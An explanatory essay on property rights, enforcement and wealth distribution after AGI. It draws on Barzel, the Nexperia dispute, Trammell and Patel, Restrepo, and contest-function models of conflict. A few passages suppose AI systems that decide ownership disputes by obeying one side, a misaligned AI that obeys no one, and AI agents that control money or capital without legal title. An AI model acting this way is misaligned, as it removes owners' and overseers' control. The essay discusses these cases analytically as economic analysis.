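# Political economy after AGI: how control of AI systems could affect property, its enforcement and the distribution of wealth

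## What a property claim rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. For physical work it would also need capable robots. Economists who write about a world with AGI mostly start with how a country's income is split between workers (the labour share) and the owners of assets (the capital share). If machines can replace workers almost everywhere, the capital share could rise to nearly all of that income. People would then live mainly on what they own, or on what owners and governments pass on to them.

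A property claim depends on other people respecting it. A family has a house because others stay out of it, partly from habit and decency and partly because they expect the police to remove them if they don't. If AI systems could do the work of police officers, soldiers, judges and tax officials, a government might no longer need the people who now enforce property claims. Whoever directed those systems could then decide which claims to honour.

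### Legal and economic rights

The economist Yoram Barzel distinguished legal property rights from economic ones. A legal right is a claim to a thing that a court would uphold. An economic right is the actual ability to use the thing, draw income from it and keep others out, with or without a legal right. In *The property rights model*, Barzel (2012) says that people ultimately want the economic right, and that the legal right is a means of getting it.

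Economic and legal rights often differ. A thief who can drive a stolen car has an economic right in it but no legal one. *Economic Property Rights* (Barzel and Allen, 2023) therefore defines the strength of an economic right as the probability, *b*, that a person's choice about a thing will take effect. *b* has a separate value for each person, each attribute of the thing and each kind of choice. In one example, the legal owner of a plot of land with minerals under it can keep others off the surface with certainty (*b* = 1). But two other people can tunnel in, and policing the tunnels costs too much, so the owner's right to exclude others from the minerals has a strength of only 0.5. On this account, squatters have weak economic rights because they can expect less help from police and courts, and their lack of a deed matters only because it reduces that help.

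Some lawyers dislike this way of talking. *The Meaning of Property Rights*, an article on how lawyers and economists use the term, warns that economists' private definitions confuse readers and could lead to bad policy.

Barzel and Allen call a burglar a part owner of the house, which sounds odd. The disagreement is about vocabulary, and consistently specifying whether ownership is legal or economic mostly resolves it.

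Enforcement joins the two kinds of right. Enforcing a claim means making it good against someone who resists it, by force as a last resort, and the enforcer is whoever commands that force. Today this is usually a state. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". Private guards may also use force, but only as far as the state permits. Weber added that organised rule needs a staff who obey and the material means of violence and administration. The staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate and partly because they fear losing their pay and honour.

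Some owners used to control the force that backed their property claims. Claassen recounts in *Property and Political Power* that in France before 1789, a lord's land gave him civil and criminal jurisdiction over the people on it. Claassen also reports the view of Jeffrey Winters, a scholar of oligarchy, that the rich in modern democracies gave up direct rule and disarmed in exchange for secure property from the state. They may never have struck such a bargain, but most owners today, including very rich ones, have little force of their own to protect their property.

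### From the register to the server hall

Suppose a woman owns a thousand shares in a company that runs AI data centres. Her claim rests on a line in a database that a broker, a securities depository or the company itself maintains. If someone deletes that line, she stops receiving dividends and can no longer vote. This is the easiest failure to repair, because old statements and backups survive and a judge can order whoever keeps the register to restore the entry.

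That remedy needs a court. If judges refuse to hear her case, or always find for the other side, the entry remains but nobody has to act on it. Managers might still pay dividends out of habit, or because they hope to sell more shares later. The company's title to its chips, its contract for electricity and its rights in the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) are also worth less if no court would uphold them.

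Judges rely on bailiffs and police to seize property, and on regulators to make banks freeze accounts. If those officials refuse to act or can't reach the property, a claimant who wins her case receives nothing. Most losing parties pay without a visit from the bailiff because they expect one if they don't, so weak enforcement can go unnoticed for years until someone refuses to pay.

Finally, a property claim rests on the guards, technicians and system administrators who physically control the site and hold the passwords. If they take orders from somebody other than the owner, the income goes elsewhere even if the register, the court and the bailiffs all work properly. Police can usually retake a building from a few guards, but retaking an AI system may be harder, because an administrator can lock the police out of the machines or send a copy of the weights abroad before they arrive. Where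 machines do the guarding and administration, control of the site depends on whose instructions those machines accept.

When one layer fails, the layer below it generally has to correct the failure. Courts can correct registers, and officials can enforce a ruling that the losing party ignores. If the officials cannot overcome whoever holds the site, the shareholder has no further recourse.

In rich countries these layers usually match, so they are hard to observe separately. They stopped matching in 2025 at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the Dutch state intervened that September, saying it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. In October a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's director and placed all but one of the company's shares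 under an administrator's management. The court upheld those measures in February 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of votes, for as long as the proceedings last. Wingtech therefore kept its title but lost the power to choose who runs the firm.

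Nexperia's Dutch head office still owns its Chinese subsidiaries on paper but says it has no control over them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reports that the Chinese unit told employees to follow local managers and reject orders from abroad. Nexperia (2026) accuses those managers of misappropriating the company's seals and opening bank accounts without permission. The head office also cannot sell the subsidiaries, because a court in Dongguan has frozen its stakes until August 2029.

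In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in a Dongguan lawsuit. Wingtech says the fines for breaching the ruling could total €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, the company says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Weber's "given territory" matters here because a Dutch judge can call on Dutch officials to transfer voting rights and collect fines, but not to enter a factory in Dongguan.

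Tom's Hardware reports that Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57% of the company's assets, most of them inside Nexperia entities that Wingtech cannot access. A small investor in Wingtech may therefore hold validly registered shares without knowing what assets back them. The case shows that an owner can keep legal title for a year or more after losing control. It is a limited guide to AGI, however, because it involves a disagreement between two working states that can each enforce their decisions at home, and much of what outsiders know comes from the parties themselves.

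### What economic models assume

Most economic models leave out all of these layers and set the legal owner's *b* to 1 and everyone else's to 0. In February 2026 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that assumptions like this one make most economic modelling of a world after AGI irrelevant or misleading. He wrote that an economic model reduces a very complicated world to a few quantities and equations, and that the hard part is choosing what to keep. Economists made their choices for an economy that people run. Many of the assumptions are so basic that papers never state them, and AGI could make several of them false at once.

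In practice, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs. Enforcing that right takes force, the capacity to monitor people, and the will to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian and colonial regimes have had plenty of force and often used it against owners. Anyone who models an economy with stable property is therefore assuming something about who governs and how, even if the model doesn't include a government.

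Kulveit does not claim that property must collapse. AI could make monitoring much cheaper, and so make fraud and theft harder. But better technology does not create the will to enforce a stranger's claim.

Some economists do allow for insecure property. In a 2010 paper by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, for example, the government may expropriate, meaning take property without the owner's consent and without full payment. Barzel and Allen object that the model takes this risk as given, so the risk works much like a tax on effort. This is a serious limitation for studying AGI, because the enforcer's behaviour is the thing most likely to change. A separate literature on conflict goes further and lets people choose between producing goods and fighting over them.

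To show how quickly unstated assumptions add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that takes ten crucial points for granted, each with a 60% chance of being right. All ten then hold in about 0.6% of cases:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

The multiplication is valid only if the ten assumptions are independent. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all depend on the same governments surviving, the chance that all ten hold could be as high as 60%. If some of them conflict, it could be zero, and Kulveit thinks some papers do combine conflicting assumptions. The 60% probability for each assumption is also only an illustration. Even if the 0.6% result were correct, it would be the chance that all ten assumptions hold, and the conclusion could still be true if some of them were false.

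The criticism also applies more strongly to some forecasts than to others. A prediction that workers' share of income will fall could still be right after a good deal of confiscation, because machines would still be doing the work whoever had seized them. But Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that wealth will concentrate among those who own capital is about which people will be rich, so it depends on today's owners, or their heirs, keeping what they have.

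### Owning an AI system and controlling it

Control of an AI system is the practical power to direct it, change it, copy it, deny it to others or shut it down. A shareholder with a thousand shares can do none of these things. She has a claim on profits and a vote, but the vote matters only if managers respect the result. The managers can direct the system as long as engineers with the necessary access credentials do what they ask. A separate firm that hosts the servers could cut the power but might have no way to instruct the system. A government can issue orders to any of them, but its control depends on whether they comply.

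Shareholders and managers have had conflicts for as long as there have been companies. Two features of AI widen the gap between title and control, and the first is that models can be copied. The owner of a stolen lorry will notice that it is gone, but if someone copies a model's weights, the original keeps running and its owner may notice nothing, despite having lost the power to exclude others. A court can later confirm the owner's title, but it cannot easily recover every copy.

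Unlike a power station, an AI system can act in a dispute over who owns it. If it runs a data centre's locks, accounts and security, it could decide the dispute in practice by obeying one side and shutting out the other. It might obey the legal owner, or an engineer who has secretly changed its instructions. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intend, might obey neither, leaving the legal owner with title to something that no person controls.

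Shares in an AI company bring income only while the property claims behind them hold, and contested claims hold only while an enforcer backs them. The enforcer needs armed forces that obey, and military technology affects how many people, and which people, those forces require. A ruler who depends on a mass army has to keep a large part of the population willing to serve, while one with automated weapons might need only a few technicians. A ruler who needs soldiers and officials also has a reason to protect their homes and savings. If machines replaced them, that reason would weaken, and wealth could shift towards whoever commanded the machines. Those people could then use the wealth to buy more weapons, which could make further shifts easier.

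## What happens to wealth if ownership stays secure

Suppose that registers, courts and police keep working after AGI arrives, so that everyone keeps what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcast host, conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs. The largest share would belong to those among them who saved most and invested for the long run.

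The essay starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit unless a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel accept both observations but think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made it less profitable.

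### Why capital has not taken over so far

Capital here means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. So far, capital has needed workers. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich buy more equipment, each piece earns less. Workers become scarce relative to equipment, and their wages go up. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if all of them dig, water gets so cheap that they earn less in total than before.

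The essay makes this argument in words. Economists often express it with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), where the capital share is:

aKʳ / (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ), with r = (s − 1)/s

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity s measures how easily capital replaces labour. Below 1, more capital means a smaller capital share, and above 1 it means a larger one. Take a = 0.4 and L = 1, and let K rise from 1 to 100. At the start the economy produces 1 unit of output, of which owners receive 0.4 and workers 0.6. Once capital has grown a hundredfold, the formula gives these results:

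| s | Capital share | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 87% | 18.4 | 2.8 |

When owners have a hundred times as much capital, they earn less than 3% of what they used to if s = 0.5, and 46 times as much if s = 2. Workers gain in every row, so labour's share of income can collapse without wages falling.

The return on each unit of capital also depends on s. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards zero when s = 0.5 but never drops below 0.16 when s = 2, so owners in the second case can keep reinvesting without driving the return to zero.

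Most historical evidence suggests an s below 1. The capital share in rich countries has moved between 20% and 40%, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which finds, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. If machines could have expanded output without workers, better machines should have made growth speed up permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. It is harder to reconcile an s below 1 with the recent rise in capital's share to 44% in American business outside farming, although its share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less.

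### What people would earn

AGI with capable robots would raise s. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo takes this to its limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where he assumes that computing power, or compute, can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that the supply of compute grows without bound.

Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed size without holding back growth. His examples of bottleneck work include energy, logistics, national security and policing, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and judging. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because a bottleneck task left to a fixed number of people would hold up everything else. In the model, AI systems therefore work as soldiers and police, and Restrepo assumes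 that whoever owns the compute keeps collecting the income from it.

From then on, people add to what computers produce but computers no longer need them. If all work is bottleneck work, output is:

Y = A(Q + H)

Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute and H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do. This share shrinks towards zero as Q grows. A worker earns what it would cost to replace her with compute. If the compute needed to replicate an hour of a nurse's work could produce $30 of output elsewhere, the nurse earns $30 an hour, even when the economy is a thousand times larger. Supplementary work pays no better, because someone would automate it if it cost more than the compute to replace it.

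Restrepo puts a human brain at perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹, the latter based on a 2023 estimate. On those figures, compute would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion brains, and labour would still get half of all income in the formula at that point. The range is wide because nobody knows how much compute it takes to do what a brain does, so the model is of little use for predicting timing.

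Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before any AI existed. A representative group of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so market wages must be at least as high as what they would make there. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to outbid data centres for scarce land or energy, though he expects AGI to make such resources more plentiful. The zone would also need someone to enforce its claim to its land.

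Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, are less confident about how workers would fare. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today already work in a partly automated economy and could lose from further automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's model also assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce, but the three economists argue that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to prevent this.

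The path to AGI also affects how suddenly wages change. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce. If compute is plentiful but automation still requires better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut one group's pay.

### Who would own the capital

Once nearly all income comes from capital, a person's income depends on what she owns. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everybody held their wealth in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

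The essay expects income inequality to rise because the capital that poorer households own is likely to earn less. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of all publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%. The essay suggests an income Gini of perhaps 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

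Inequality would rise no further if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But small differences compound. Suppose two heirs start with equal fortunes that both earn 15% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends a third of each year's income, so her fortune grows by 10% a year. After 30 years the first heir is almost four times as rich as the second, and after a century about 85 times. In the old economy, many such savers would have driven down their own returns, but saving has much less effect on returns once capital no longer needs workers.

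Rich investors may also earn higher returns than others. New firms often do most of their growing while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel think this trend will continue, because outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology. They acknowledge that AI could make such firms easier to value or make it cheaper to pool small savings, either of which would narrow the gap in returns.

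Founders have so far kept old fortunes from dominating, because a person with a good idea and no money could overtake an heir. That will no longer be possible when AI systems start the companies and somebody already owns those systems. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up. For 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and putting underused workers to better use, but this stops working once workers add little to output. A country's income would then depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

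How much risk people take would also affect who ends up wealthy. Investors can use a formula called the Kelly rule to work out how much to stake if they want to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means growing it quickly while never betting so much that one loss ruins them. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

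### Doubts about the premises

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will keep paying for human work because a human did it. He notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, while new jobs appeared that nobody could have predicted. He expects AI-made art to make human art more valuable.

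The farming example doesn't help much here. Displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do, and AGI by definition could do nearly all of the new jobs too. Consumers' preference for work done by humans is a better reason for doubt. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, whom no amount of compute could replace because spectators want to watch people struggle. They also cite evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment.

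But some surviving human jobs would not be enough to keep labour's share up, because spending on them would have to keep pace with an economy that machines were expanding very fast. Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation allows athletes and actors to stay in work, as long as customers do not shift their spending rapidly towards human-made things as machine-made things become plentiful. If they did, the essay's reasoning implies that labour's share could rise. People's current spending is a weak guide to what they would buy if they were a hundred times richer.

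Ben Thompson also finds it odd that such a capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and lists the conditions the forecast needs. The essay that makes the forecast includes some of them, such as high returns to capital and little redistribution. Mowshowitz adds others: people remain the main owners of capital, they make sensible investment decisions although AI systems outthink them, and everyone respects private property indefinitely, even ownership of galaxies. He agrees that extreme inequality follows if all of these hold, which he calls basic mathematics, but he doesn't believe such a world could come about.

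Trammell and Patel can accept much of this without changing their argument. They write that they aim only to explore what follows if Piketty's model describes a world where capital drives growth, not to cover every other thought about AGI. They take no position on whether property survives. Readers who treat the essay as investment advice are themselves assuming that it does, although the essay's passage on how to end up among the winners makes that easy.

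### Losing a share without losing any property

One of TheZvi's objections applies even if everyone obeys property law. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, he expects them to invest it better than people can and to end up with nearly all of it. Kulveit made a similar point in a comment under the essay, citing a May 2024 argument by Beren Millidge, another AI researcher.

Beren's model for this is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was land. Within a century or two they had become a minor force, including in many countries where nobody took their estates by violence, even though factories and railways needed huge investments that should have favored the owners of capital. New kinds of capital earned more than land and could expand much further. Industrialists often began with a small loan and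 one factory or mine, then reinvested the profits until they were richer than the landowners. Landowners could not simply raise rents to capture those profits, because they knew farming and had little idea what a factory on their land might earn.

Beren expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way, with AI systems in the industrialists' place. If newcomers get even 1% of the value in each round of growth, the existing owners' share of the economy shrinks geometrically, falling to half after 69 rounds. Beren guesses that in today's economy newcomers get more than half of the value.

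That arithmetic slightly overstates how fast the old owners' share would fall, because only newly created wealth can leak. Suppose total wealth grows 15% a year. The old owners' share would take more than 500 years to halve if 1% of their gains leaked each year, but only about ten years if half did. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the leak. Beren cites the history of the aristocracy as evidence but gives no measurements. Even with half the gains leaking, the old owners' own wealth would grow 7.5% a year, turning $100 into about $875 in 30 years. They could still be unable to afford things in fixed supply, such as well-placed land, if the newcomers wanted those too.

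Investors can protect themselves against picking the wrong assets by owning a bit of everything. A landowner who had sold his estate and bought shares in every canal, mill and railway would not have had to guess which would succeed. An index fund does roughly this for companies on a stock exchange. Scott Alexander recommends index funds in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier essay on wealth after AGI. He thinks picking AI shares is riskier, and recalls that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution.

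But an index fund buys a company when it lists, and by then much of the growth may be over. Beren doubts that anyone could index all the start-ups even in Silicon Valley, and notes that successful young firms often need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Index funds do capture some private growth, because listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. AI companies also currently need so much money for data centres that they have to sell much of their ownership to outsiders. So for now, indexing probably does a good deal to slow the decline in existing investors' share of wealth. It would do little about firms that could fund their own expansion from profits and had no reason to sell shares.

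Whether AI systems gain any of the wealth that owners lose depends on who is allowed to own property. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, a person owns the AI entrepreneur and its profits. Beren imagines independent AI agents that keep what they earn. A law could forbid this, but an AI that runs a company's accounts might still have an economic right to the money without a legal one. An index investor with a tiny stake in thousands of firms has little reason to monitor any one of them.

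### Adding a risk of expropriation

All of these calculations set the chance of confiscation at zero. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much that matters. An owner has $100 that grows 15% a year. After 30 years it has become about $6,600:

100 × 1.15³⁰ ≈ 6,600

If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone takes all of the owner's wealth, the chance of keeping it for 30 years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and its expected value falls to about $1,400. That figure is a misleading guide to what the owner should expect, because it averages a 21% chance of $6,600 with a 79% chance of nothing. The owner is more likely than not to have lost everything by year 14.

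An investor who followed the Kelly rule would never stake her whole fortune on that bet. If she had a safe place that earned nothing, she would keep about 38% of her wealth there and restore that proportion every year. In the middle outcome, she loses the exposed part once in 30 years and finishes with about $500. That is a small fraction of $6,600, and it requires a store of wealth that the confiscator can't reach. Most of the heirs who reinvested everything in the most productive capital, and who were expected to end up owning nearly everything, would be ruined.

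The result depends on when the risk comes. If the owner faced a single 50% risk in the year AGI arrived and none afterwards, the expected value after 30 years would be about $3,300, and owners who got through that first year could plan as Trammell and Patel describe. A constant yearly risk is worse for fortunes meant to last for generations. Inequality could still become just as extreme, but different people would be the richest.

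The 5% risk also stays fixed whatever anyone does. In practice, a bigger fortune is more worth taking, and the risk would depend on how much others spent trying to seize it and how much the owner spent guarding it.

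## How goods are divided when nobody enforces property

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) uses "anarchy" for any situation where people seize and defend resources with no authority above them. A book version of the paper (2009) opens with examples ranging from states competing for the world's resources to gangs in Prohibition Chicago and male elephant seals. Such anarchy can be quite orderly, because people may settle into a stable pattern of who holds what even without an enforcer.

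### Gold claims in California

Hirshleifer's list also includes the miners of the California gold rush, which began in 1848, when no government there could do much to enforce land claims. The economist John Umbeck used the camps to test where property comes from. In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), he tied ownership to keeping other people out, which is close to Barzel's economic right. In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), he argued that an agreement about ownership lasts only if it gives each person at least what he could take and hold by force. Most miners had guns and were about equally able to fight, so the theory predicts plots of roughly equal value, with smaller plots where the ground was richer. Umbeck found this pattern in the rules that miners wrote for their districts.

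Other researchers doubt that those rules made anyone's claim secure. *Order Without Law?* describes the gold rush as a race for a few very rich deposits. The district codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers, who took over other people's claims, as with those of the holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. According to Clay and Wright's *Gold Rush Legacy*, jumping became the most common way to get a claim because the rules often favoured whoever would work it sooner.

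Eyewitness accounts give a calmer picture. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* uses them to argue that miners left each other's claims alone because they expected the holders to defend their rights. Arbitrators settled disputes, and the losers accepted their decisions without anyone having to use force. Both pictures could be right, because miners may have faithfully followed a code that let claims change hands quickly. Violence could then have been rare even though individual holders had little security.

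### Choosing between production and arms

Umbeck's miners were about equally strong. To see what happens when the two sides differ, it helps to start with a model where they are the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard version. Two parties each have resources R, which stand for their labour, land and machines. Each puts an amount g into arms and uses the rest to produce goods, one unit for one unit. Total output is:

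Y = 2R − g₁ − g₂

Neither party has a secure claim to any of this output. A contest function, a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its share of the disputed goods, divides it between them. Party 1's share is:

p₁ = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)

The share can also be read as party 1's chance of winning everything in a fight. Parties who are indifferent to risk make the same choices under either reading, so the model covers both open war and a settlement that two armed sides reach without fighting.

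The exponent m measures how decisive superior force is. A party with twice as many arms as its opponent gets 59% of output if m = 0.5, 67% if m = 1 and 80% if m = 2.

Party 1 chooses g₁ to make p₁Y as large as possible. One more unit of arms raises its share by mp₁p₂/g₁, and each unit of share is worth Y. The same unit of arms reduces output by one, of which party 1 would have kept p₁. At the best choice the gain equals the loss, and cancelling p₁ leaves:

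g₁ = mp₂Y

When the two sides are identical, p₂ is ½ and Y is 2(R − g), so g = m(R − g), which gives:

g = mR / (1 + m)

Each side therefore spends half its resources on arms if m = 1 and two thirds if m = 2. This spending gives neither side an advantage, because each still gets half of the output. Each ends up with R/(1 + m), when it could have had R if neither had armed. But neither can safely disarm alone, since under this formula even a tiny amount of arms takes everything from an unarmed opponent.

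Starting out richer may not help. Suppose party 1 has 140 units of resources, party 2 has 60, and m = 1. An extra unit of arms is worth the same to both, so each spends 50 units on arms and ends up with 50 units of goods. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It holds fully only when the gap in resources is moderate. With m = 1, a party with less than a third of its rival's resources runs out before it can match the rival's arms.

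The more productive party can even end up with less than the other. Suppose party 1 can make four times as many goods as party 2 from each unit of resources. It then gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms itself half as much as party 2 and gets a third of the total goods. Party 1 ends up with 0.83R instead of the 4R it would have had under secure property, while party 2 gets 1.67R instead of R. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) uses a more general model and also finds that a party's power falls as its resources become more valuable in production. It adds that two parties without property rights won't necessarily fight, even if they meet only once, but that one may dominate the other while they cooperate.

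People in laboratory experiments behave somewhat like this. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in which pairs of subjects divided their endowments between producing and taking. Subjects produced less when taking became more effective, and in some versions their incomes were more equal than their endowments. It is much less clear how well the formula describes real wars. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of a contest function.

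### When one side has better arms

Now return to equal resources and equal productivity, keep m = 1, and make party 1's arms *a* times as effective:

p₁ = ag₁ / (ag₁ + g₂)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas use an equivalent formula for a party that has the advantage of defending. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, interpret the same kind of advantage as better military technology or favourable geography.

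The rule for the best choice does not change, so g₁ = p₂Y and g₂ = p₁Y. The shares add up to 1, so total spending on arms equals Y. Since arms and output together use up 2R, each must equal R. That makes g₁ = p₂R and g₂ = p₁R. Putting these into the ratio of the shares gives:

p₁/p₂ = ag₁/g₂ = ap₂/p₁

Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ and taking the square root gives:

p₁/p₂ = √a

If *a* is 100, the shares are 10 to 1. Party 1 spends 9% of its resources on arms and takes 91% of output, while party 2 spends 91% on arms and keeps 9%. The weaker party arms so heavily because it would lose most of what it produced, so it gives up little by producing less.

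The stronger party also loses. It gets 0.91R because total output is only R, but it could have had R if both sides had disarmed and respected each other's property. With m = 1, this is true however large *a* becomes. A party strong enough to stop the other from arming would do better to let the other produce and then take a share, which is roughly how the economist Mancur Olson explained why bandits become rulers.

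For example, party 1 could be a government or company whose AI systems design and operate its weapons, and party 2 could be everyone who lacks such systems. The value of 100 is invented, and nobody knows how large an advantage AI would give. AI systems that can fight can probably also work, which changes the result. If AI made party 1 twice as good at both fighting and working, the two effects would cancel out and each side would get half of the output.

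That balance lasts until party 1 is three times as good at both, when party 2 is spending everything it has on arms. For a larger advantage k, party 1 spends a fraction x of its resources on arms, where:

kx² + 2x = 1

At k = 100, x is again about 9%, and party 1 takes 90% of a much larger output. Party 2 gets the other 10%, about nine times what it could have produced in peace. This result is hard to believe. It comes from the assumption that everything party 1 makes is exposed to attack, but a party with that much technology could probably defend its output well.

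### The cost of guarding

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish weapons, which can only be used to take property, from fortifications, which can only be used to protect it. They show that an equilibrium can exist in which nobody buys weapons and every claim is fully secure.

A simple example with invented numbers shows when this happens. An owner has goods worth 100 and spends H on guards. An attacker sees the guards and then spends G on weapons. The owner keeps:

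100H / (H + tG)

Here t is the effectiveness of attack relative to defence. The first unit spent on weapons brings the attacker 100t/H, so an attack is not worth starting if the owner spends at least 100t on guards. The best choices for both sides are:

| t | Owner's spending on guards | Attacker's spending on weapons | Goods the owner keeps | Left after paying the guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
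| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 25 | 12.5 |

When t is 0.5 or less, the owner's best choice is to deter all attacks. Above that, full deterrence costs too much, so the owner accepts losses and hires fewer guards. Low spending on security can therefore occur either when property is safe or when it is barely worth defending.

Duffy and Kim tested a related model with groups of ten people over 30 rounds. In each round, people chose to be producers or predators, and producers decided how much of their time to spend on defence. The experimenters set the effectiveness of predation at 3.4, for which the theory predicts that 77% of people become predators and that producers spend 77% of their time on defence. The groups came fairly close to these predictions, but producers often spent too little time on defence, which attracted too many predators. In a few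 rounds of one session, everybody became a predator and nobody produced anything.

In other sessions an eleventh player, acting as a government, decided how much time all the producers had to spend on defence. If the level was high enough, everyone did better as a producer than as a predator. By the model's formulas, people then consume about four times as much as under anarchy, even though they still spend most of their time on defence. The groups with a government reached this outcome faster and more consistently than the groups without one reached theirs. But the experimenters paid the government player exactly what a producer earned, so that player, unlike many real enforcers, had no reason to exploit anyone.

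AI could raise or lower t, the effectiveness of attack. Automated surveillance and software that checks every transaction would reduce t by making guarding cheaper, while cheap autonomous weapons or automated hacking would increase it. The overall effect would probably differ between kinds of property. For example, a warehouse might become easier to protect while model weights became easier to steal.

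An advantage for attackers may also have less effect on how often people fight than the table suggests. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon used the European record to test the idea that such an advantage causes war, and found the support "decidedly mixed". *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage moves towards attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle.

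### How cheap AI could help the weaker side

If arms become cheaper for both sides equally, the division of goods does not change. For example, if both sides' arms become ten times as effective, the factors of ten cancel in the contest function, and each side spends as much and gets as much as before. The division changes when one side gains an advantage the other lacks, or loses one it had. In the earlier example, if party 2 obtained a copy of party 1's AI and reduced its disadvantage from a factor of 100 to a factor of 4, party 1's share would fall from 91% to 67%.

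Cheaper guarding would also help people who own little and can't afford private security. In the table, an owner who faces t = 1 ends up with 25, but would end up with 90 if better monitoring lowered t to 0.1.

Weaker parties might gain most in disputes settled without force. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply the contest function to lawsuits and lobbying, where each side spends money on evidence and arguments. Suppose a landlord pays for 100 hours of legal work and a tenant can afford one. With equally good cases and m = 1, the tenant has about a 1% chance of winning. If both also get 100 free hours of work from an AI lawyer, the tenant's chance rises to 34%. The gain disappears if the landlord can buy a hundred times as much AI as the tenant. In their version, the result also depends on how biased the judge is and how well the court can tell good claims from bad ones. Better arguments might not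 help much with a judge who has already decided.

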